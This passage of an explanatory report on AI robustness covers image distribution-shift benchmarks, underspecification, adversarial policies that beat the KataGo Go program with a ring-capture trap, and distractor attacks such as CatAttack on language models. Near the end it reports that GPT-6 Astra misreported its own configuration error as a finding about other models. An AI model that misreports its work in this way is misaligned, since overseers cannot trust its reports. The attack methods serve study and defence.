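Finally, each certificate applies to only one picture. A developer can certify every picture in a test set, but the next picture from the camera needs a new certificate, whose radius may be close to zero. Certified accuracy is therefore an average over a sample, with the same limits as any other test score.

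## Tests on new images, places and weather

A certificate doesn't cover rain, a new camera or a different hospital, so researchers have to test networks under such changes. They collect or create pictures that differ from the training pictures, without attacking the network, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The best-known of these tests date from 2019 and 2020.

### Collecting a test set a second time

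The mildest change is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used. They paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed. They also collected 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10.

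Every network did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best network lost 2.9 percentage points, while older ones lost 8 to 12.

Chance can't explain losses this large, because the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one point either way. Another suspect was the old test set itself, since developers had spent years adjusting their networks to do well on it. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. The ImageNet results followed a line:

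new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that their pictures were slightly harder than the originals, although they had tried to match them. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the scores were almost the same as on the originals. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore change a score by ten points, even when the source, classes and instructions are the same.

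### Corruptions, viewpoints and field data

Larger changes are easier to study if the tester controls them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that add 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test pictures, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each kind comes in five strengths. The resulting test, ImageNet-C, scores a network f on corruption c by comparing its errors E with AlexNet's over the five strengths s:

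CE(c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, so it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted pictures. But ResNet-50 was also much better on clean pictures. After subtracting each network's errors on clean pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in robustness to corruption from AlexNet to the ResNets.

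ObjectNet tests whether networks can recognize household objects in unusual views. Its makers paid people to photograph the objects with a phone app, varying the background and angle. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 pictures in them. Leading networks of the time scored about 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that many of the scenes contain several objects, while the networks were built to name only one. Some of the drop may therefore come from difficulty finding the right object rather than from the unusual angles.

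Both tests use purpose-made pictures. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead brings together ten datasets from people whose work already involved changing conditions, such as pathologists and ecologists. One tests whether a network can detect tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Another tests whether it can identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places. A third uses satellite pictures taken years after the training pictures, and scores the network on the region where it does worst.

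| What is new | Measure | Conditions covered in training | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Later years, worst region | accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |

(The F1 score combines how many of a species' pictures the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species. Averaging over species gives rare animals as much weight as common ones.)

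Such a drop can occur partly because the new pictures are harder, not only because they are unfamiliar. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that finds ears of wheat, trained in Europe and tested in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the program would do worse there even with North American training data. Where it could, the team therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included the new conditions and tested both networks on the same pictures, as it did for the satellite data. For the hospitals, the team compared scores on different pictures, so harder slides may account for some of the 23-point drop.

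Three training methods designed to cope with changed conditions scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the new hospital, below the 70.3% from ordinary training, though results varied by six to eight points between runs.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Networks have improved greatly on the three ImageNet-based tests. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with about seven billion adjustable numbers that learns from pictures without labels, and compares it with similarly ambitious networks. One of the strongest of these, Perception Encoder, learns from pictures paired with text. For each network, the researchers trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet. The older ObjectNet figure below comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

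| Test | Result from 2019 or 2020 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test set | 82.9% (best network of Recht's study) | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet, re-collected test set | 72.2% (same network) | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 76.7 (ResNet-50) | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (ResNet-50) | 79.0% | 80.2% |

The new networks are also far larger than the old ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training data. Still, the ObjectNet drop of 2019 is out of date as a description of current systems.

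On the hospital test, networks trained in the ordinary way still lose accuracy at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (September 2026) reported that a network trained from scratch on images from three hospitals got 96.6% right on unseen images from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. The network's design dates from 2016, so a large modern network might do better. Changing the design can help a little. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) built rotational symmetry into a network, which suits tissue slides because they have no right way up, and this raised accuracy on new slides by 2.25 points overall.

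### The line between old and new accuracy

Recht's line is one case of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. They converted both accuracies to standard deviations with Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point can halve the errors.

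On this scale the points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy for 219 ImageNet networks on Recht's new test set, and 98.4% for the satellite pictures. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever off it. Where such a line holds, a developer can predict a network's accuracy in the new conditions from its ordinary test score, even if the two scores are far apart.

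Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose that pictures from two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new conditions, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move a little in some random direction. For any classifier with a flat boundary through the midpoint,

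Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the old data will get about 81.5% on the new data, one with 95% will get 87.5%, and one with 99% will get 94.8%. The random movement hardly matters, for the same reason that random noise did little damage in the attack experiments. Under the model, the line should fail when an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the movement, because two classifiers with equal old accuracy may then have very different new accuracy.

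The line also fails in some cases without an adversary. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The line also accounted for only 44% of the variation after they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%, as their model predicts.

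*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make models that are more accurate on the original data do worse on new data. A developer therefore can't assume that the two accuracies are linearly related for a particular change in conditions. Checking this requires labelled pictures from the new conditions, and a developer who has those can measure the accuracy directly.

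### What web-scale training changed

The models that most clearly score above the line never trained on the benchmark. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. This is called zero-shot use because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task. In *GRPO-TTA* (2026), one version of CLIP scores 66.7% on the original ImageNet test and 60.9% on the re-collected one. Recht's line predicts about 54% for a network with the same original score.

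Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning patterns specific to the training collection. Miller and colleagues found something similar when they used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without further training. The networks still scored lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, but the gap was smaller than usual. When the team trained such networks further on CIFAR-10, the networks became more accurate, but the gap returned to what is usual for networks of that accuracy.

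Training on web data helps less with kinds of pictures that are rare on the web. *WildIng* (2026) tested CLIP on two sets of wildlife photographs from a collection CLIP had not trained on, and CLIP got 39.1% and 34.7% right. A model adapted to wildlife got 50.1% and 40.0%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that zero-shot CLIP scored consistently low on the WILDS camera and satellite data, and that further training on the task greatly improved the scores. Anyone using such a model for wildlife surveys therefore still needs labelled pictures, and still has to check how well its accuracy carries over to new cameras.

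Web-scale training also makes it hard to know what counts as new. Han, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaLoop*, generated visual puzzles, such as mazes and tangled paths, in a standard version and a changed version with larger grids or unfamiliar drawing styles. A small model trained on the standard puzzles fell from 49.9% to 23.9% on the changed ones. The leading general models, which had no training on these puzzles, also did worse:

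| Model | Standard puzzles | Changed puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 40.0% |

Neither version was familiar to these three models, so much of their drop probably reflects harder puzzles. Part of the small model's drop could have the same cause. Outsiders generally can't inspect the training data of commercial models, which they would need to separate the effects of difficulty and novelty.

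### Networks that tie on the standard test

A number called the seed determines the random values that a network's adjustable numbers have when training starts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. The copies did practically equally well on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most heavily pixelated pictures from ImageNet-C, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so the better copies got roughly 50% more pictures right than the worse ones. A copy's score on the standard test did not detectably predict its score on the damaged pictures.

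D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different networks do equally well on the training data and the standard test, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

A small example shows why more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose that a tumour detector can use two cues, the shape of the cells and the colour of the stain. Each cue is +1 if it suggests a tumour and −1 if it doesn't. At the hospitals that supplied the data, the two cues always agree, and they are right on 95% of the pictures. The detector reports a tumour if

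w × shape + (1 − w) × colour

is above zero, and training has to choose a value of w between 0 and 1. Since the cues agree, every such value gives the same answer on every picture, and so the same score of 95%. Nothing in the data favours one value over another, and the seed decides.

Suppose a new hospital uses a different stain, so that colour is right only half the time, while shape is still right 95% of the time. When the cues conflict, a detector with w = 0.8 follows shape and one with w = 0.2 follows colour, so the first scores 95% at the new hospital and the second 50%. A million more test pictures from the old hospitals would not reveal this difference. Even if the cues conflicted on one old picture in a thousand, the two detectors' scores could differ by at most 0.1 points, about as much as scores ordinarily varied between seeds in the ImageNet experiment. The developer needs pictures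 on which the cues conflict, but won't know to look for them without first suspecting that the stain matters.

Real networks have thousands of cues, but the hospital results look much like this example. Koh and colleagues note that the hospitals probably differ mainly in staining, and Miller and colleagues also found a range of about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues saw a milder version in ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their final training. The networks' scores varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

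A larger network with far more training data had the same problem. The team tested 30 copies of this network, which had first learned from about 300 million pictures. These copies varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on low-contrast pictures (1.9 points against 0.8) and on ObjectNet (0.5 against 0.2).

These results are compatible with the straight lines, which describe networks whose standard scores range from poor to excellent. Underspecification concerns the scatter among networks with the same score. That scatter was small on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points among the ResNet-50 copies, but large for pixelation and new hospitals. A developer who has only the standard score doesn't know whether the network will meet a change that produces small or large scatter.

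### Robustness to attacks and to natural change

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as a network's average performance on image changes chosen without regard to that network. Robustness to attack depends on its performance in the worst case, so a network could have one kind of robustness without the other.

Some evidence suggests that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes go together. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways, and counted how often a network's answer changed from one frame to the next. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks, gave noticeably steadier answers. Training against attacks can therefore help with natural changes, but attackers had already found a way round this defence, so the network was not robust to attack.

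Other tests also suggest that resistance to ordinary image changes does not ensure resistance to adversarial attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested a small version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The model still performed well when images were blurred, compressed or stripped of colour, but a plain PGD attack ruined its performance on every measure. The digit networks that Goodfellow's team trained with random noise were also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) describes earlier work arguing that resistance to small pixel changes is unrelated to resistance to rotation and shifting, but notes that such comparisons covered only a few natural changes.

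D'Amour and colleagues also studied simplified networks that had equal test scores and differed only in their random parts. They could construct a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and left another's almost unchanged. So a shift can badly harm the network in use even if it is harmless to most networks of the same kind.

On this evidence, robustness to natural changes and robustness to attacks are poor predictors of each other. Adversarial training may make a system somewhat more stable under natural changes, but good performance in fog or at a new hospital is almost no evidence that a system can withstand an attack.

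### Changes outside the benchmarks

Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with large drops in performance and left out several that showed none, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places. The 23-point loss at a new hospital is therefore not an estimate of the typical loss from a change of location.

Corruption tests may also exaggerate the danger by giving a system no chance to adjust. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who point out that ImageNet-C treats every damaged picture as if the system had never seen that kind of damage before. A camera that has been in fog for ten minutes will probably still be in fog a minute later, and a system could adjust in that time.

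A good score can also mislead. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that performance on 15 varied image corruptions would indicate general robustness. They discouraged developers from training on these corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one type of blur didn't help with others. Koh and colleagues cite networks that withstood corruptions but not a change of dataset, and a method that improved results on a standard image collection but consistently worsened them on satellite images.

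These tests cover only changes that somebody thought of and could photograph or simulate. The 15 corruptions include snow, frost and fog but not rain, and the test applies them one at a time. Testing every pair at every combination of strengths would take 2,625 conditions instead of 75. A developer whose written domain includes rain has to collect rainy pictures, and the score will cover only the kinds of rain, road and camera that appear in them.

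## Weaknesses found in Go programs and language models

Most of the networks described so far do about as well as people or worse, so their errors might just reflect limited ability. The board game Go can be used to test this, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. A program that trains by playing Go should also have already met opponents that exploited its mistakes.

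KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the tests began, combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search uses these to explore how the game might continue, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger. KataGo learned through self-play, playing against itself and adjusting the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.

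Self-play resembles adversarial training, and idealised versions of it provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far the real program falls short of that ideal. The usual measure is

exploitability = best average result any opponent can get − result under perfect play

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, perfect play in a fair game scores 0.5 on average. A program's exploitability is how far above 0.5 the best possible opponent would score against it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the best opponent, but any known opponent gives a lower bound. The team found one that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

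### Training an opponent for one program

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. However, the team could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, which *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares to reading KataGo's mind. They couldn't see the network's internal numbers, and KataGo didn't learn during the attack. The training worked as follows:

1. A new network, starting from random numbers, played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo.
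2. It learned only from its own moves. If it had also learned from KataGo's, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.
3. In its search, it used its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for the replies. It therefore planned against the moves KataGo was likely to make, even if they were bad ones.
4. It started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the team switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

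A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary first exploited a weakness that was almost a technicality, getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

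The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost every game. But they repeated the procedure against the patched program and got a second adversary with a completely different strategy. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

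The second adversary is a poor Go player. It ranked at about the level of a novice over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the team also beat it. Almost any amateur beats the adversary, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional, so no single rating of playing strength can describe all three results.

### The ring on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Once placed, the stones do not move, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to it are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a player can lose a very large group in a single move.

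The adversary's strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group. Suppose the adversary is White. It places a small cluster of stones that looks lost, and KataGo, playing Black, surrounds the cluster with stones that join into a closed ring. White then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between the inner cluster and the outer stones. For most of this time, Black could easily save the ring by connecting it to another black group or capturing some of the stones around it, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late.

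In one game the team analysed, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. White began to build the inner cluster at move 20 and to surround the ring at move 74. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

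To check that the ring itself was responsible, the team took positions with a ring and broke it by changing a single stone or a pair of neighbouring stones. They chose changes that had almost no effect on the score, which groups were safe or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. These changes resemble the tiny ones that fool image classifiers, except that people can describe them and recognise them on a board.

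David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare. He also proposed that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. Such a rule could go wrong if the network counted a group's liberties by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours and adding them up. Each count would travel outwards once in a line of stones, but in a ring the counts would travel all the way round and get added again, so a ring with four liberties might look as if it had eight. Wang and colleagues didn't establish which rule the network uses, but they found that a few of its internal channels, in layer 26, responded very differently to whole and broken rings. The error may start in an earlier layer.

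### How far more search helps

A deeper search should eventually find the trap, since it would reach the capture itself. The adversary's win rate did fall as KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is clear. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

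The team also picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. However, the finished adversary, which had trained against opponents that searched more, set longer traps. In a sample of games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

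Two extra moves make a search much larger. If each turn offers five plausible moves, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to play the next six moves and 5⁸ = 390,625 ways to play the next eight, or 25 times as many. KataGo's network directs the search towards moves that look good, but this helps little when the network misjudges the ring. When the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

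### Other programs and human players

The adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs stronger than any person. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was planning as if it were still playing KataGo.

People were better at adapting the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a program's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on one popular server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several more programs.

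Enthusiasts and professionals had practiced against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, although a person can learn to exploit the ring by studying game records. Years of ordinary use had evidently produced too few such positions for anyone to notice the pattern.

The essay that compared the team's access to mind-reading claims in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs. Whether that is true depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman at beating opponents who are trying to play good Go, but that describes its strength only against those opponents.

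### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This protected KataGo against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against one later network searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about half the computing power already used. It began winning again, still by capturing rings, and took 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

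In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) considered Go an unusually favourable case for defenders, because an attacker has few legal moves, robustness shouldn't reduce playing strength, and a person can teach a novice to avoid the ring. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each one.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer and used more than twice as much of the special training as before. For the second, the team alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

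The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines each point on the board with its near neighbours, layer by layer, and so might favour local rules. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of the best humans.

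| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
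| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Comparisons between rows need to account for the number of visits, which affects the win rate. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the institute behind the work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search increased to 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

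In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Over the nine rounds of adversarial training, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, given at least a little search. But it lost to the next adversary, whose rings differed in size, position or the shape of the stones inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning how to handle rings in general.

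The vision transformer result counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. At 512 visits, the new program lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because it gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it doesn't already use. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

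Combining convolutional and transformer layers may make Go programs harder to attack. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates the two, and substantially reduced the ring adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe such a mixed network as more robust but still vulnerable. Resisting an existing adversary is also easier than resisting a retrained one, as KataGo's first defence showed when it did the first but not the second.

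Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defences in the nine-round experiment. The team suggests looking for more efficient ways to find varied attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or letting a program update itself during an attack.

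They also expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications than in Go. That seems likely, though their attackers could make unlimited queries to a fixed copy of the program, whereas the operator of a real system could limit queries or change the system.

### Irrelevant details in language-model problems

A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Its inputs are even more open-ended than photographs, since a user can type anything, and developers seldom state a domain as the maker of a road-sign reader might. Text also has no natural counterpart to changing each pixel by a few shades, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a question. Testers therefore often change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and check whether the answer changes.

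In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates with variable names and numbers. Every model they tested became less accurate when only the numbers changed. They also added clauses that sounded relevant but weren't. In a problem of this kind, a farmer picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, five of them rather small, and the model has to work out how many apples there are. A model that subtracts the five small apples answers 65 instead of 70. Such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

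The extra text doesn't have to sound relevant. *CatAttack* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) used a cheaper model to search for sentences that cause mistakes when added to a mathematics problem. One was a remark about how much cats sleep. The sentences also worked on stronger models that reason step by step before answering, and raised the chance of a wrong answer by more than 300%. Errors can still be uncommon after an increase of that size. If a model normally gets 2% of problems wrong, a 300% increase brings that to 8%.

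Neither result indicates how often the much more capable models of late 2026 fail. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and is therefore harder to describe. This is one experienced user's judgement, made without a controlled test. Models from 2026 did score lower on the altered visual puzzles described earlier, though probably in large part because the altered puzzles were harder.

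Repeating the old tests on new models would give limited evidence of robustness, because the problems and the distracting sentences are public and a new model may have trained on them, much as KataGo trained on the first rings. A good score would then show only that the model can handle those distractions. The Go results suggest that searching for new weaknesses is a better test. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, also fails on some inputs that people design to defeat it.

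### Models that tie on a benchmark index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored the results against the standard for human employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

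*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A developer choosing between the two on the index alone would have had no reason to expect so large a difference. None of the six models met the employee standard.

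An overall score can also hide differences between models on individual benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks, Fable leads 167 to 164, while Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record. The two-point overall lead means little, because Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, the same as Lee's score for Astra.

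Other sets of tasks produce other rankings. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Epoch's set of tasks is much smaller, so very poor results on two or three of them could account for much of the 17-point gap. The gap is good evidence that an index score doesn't determine performance on a particular job, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

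Some of the failures in these tests would be hard to predict from a high average score, though the tests don't measure brittleness in the narrow sense because nobody altered an input. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

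### Whether scale and longer reasoning remove brittleness

More capable models fail less often on many tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If this continues, many of the weaknesses people can describe today will soon be gone.

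Longer reasoning gives a model a chance to correct its mistakes. The clearest measurements of a similar effect come from Go, where increasing KataGo's search from 512 to 4,096 visits after the nine rounds of defence cut the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%.

Extra reasoning corrects some errors much better than others. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its attempts at a problem, and the errors are independent. If it makes five attempts and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But if a flaw in the model makes every attempt at the problem fail, more attempts won't help. Attackers look for problems that expose such flaws. KataGo's search has this weakness because the same network evaluates every position it reaches. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, it repeats the error in thousands of continuations until one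 of them reaches the capture.

A language model that checks its own reasoning may be in a similar position, since the same network produces both the reasoning and the check. The models that *CatAttack* misled already reasoned step by step, and GPT-6 Astra misread its failed runs even though it had set the limit that made them fail. But a language model can also use outside checks that don't share its weaknesses, such as running a program or looking up a source.

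Greater ability did not make KataGo robust, although it may have made its weaknesses harder to find. The defences did make attacks more difficult, at least when the program searched deeply. Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each gain in win rate against the adversarially trained network than against the original, and they think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical.

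## Specifying a domain and detecting when a system has left it

Learned systems still have weaknesses even when they are more capable or have been trained against attacks, so engineers who put them into aircraft, trains and cars also try to limit where they operate. They specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD), test the system under those conditions, and add runtime monitors to detect when it has left them.

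### How engineers write an ODD

An ODD usually starts as a list of parameters with a permitted range for each. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call this list the taxonomy and call the relationships between the parameters the ontology. For example, how tightly a car can turn depends on its speed, and the right landing speed for an aircraft depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often write the ranges easily. The relationships are much harder, and Christensen and colleagues consider some almost impossible to define in advance.

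The runway-finding network that Dario and colleagues studied has a fairly typical operational design domain (ODD). The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone for exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side. The ODD also limits how far the aircraft may tilt or turn.

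Instruments can measure whether an aircraft is inside the cone. Checking for "clear" daylight is harder, because somebody has to define "clear" and provide a sensor that can detect it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2025 German railway specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which says that one purpose of an ODD is to help developers work out what they must measure to know when the system has reached its limits. Mistakes in the first version of an ODD tend to be slow and expensive to fix.

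Listing a condition in the ODD doesn't make the system safe in it. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though no part has broken, for instance because a camera system misjudges a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. For a road-sign reader, the four groups might look like this:

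| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain, in which tests found few errors | Low sun, in which tests found many errors |
| Unknown | A new sign design that nobody tested but the reader handles | A reflection from a wet lorry that nobody tested and the reader takes for a sign |

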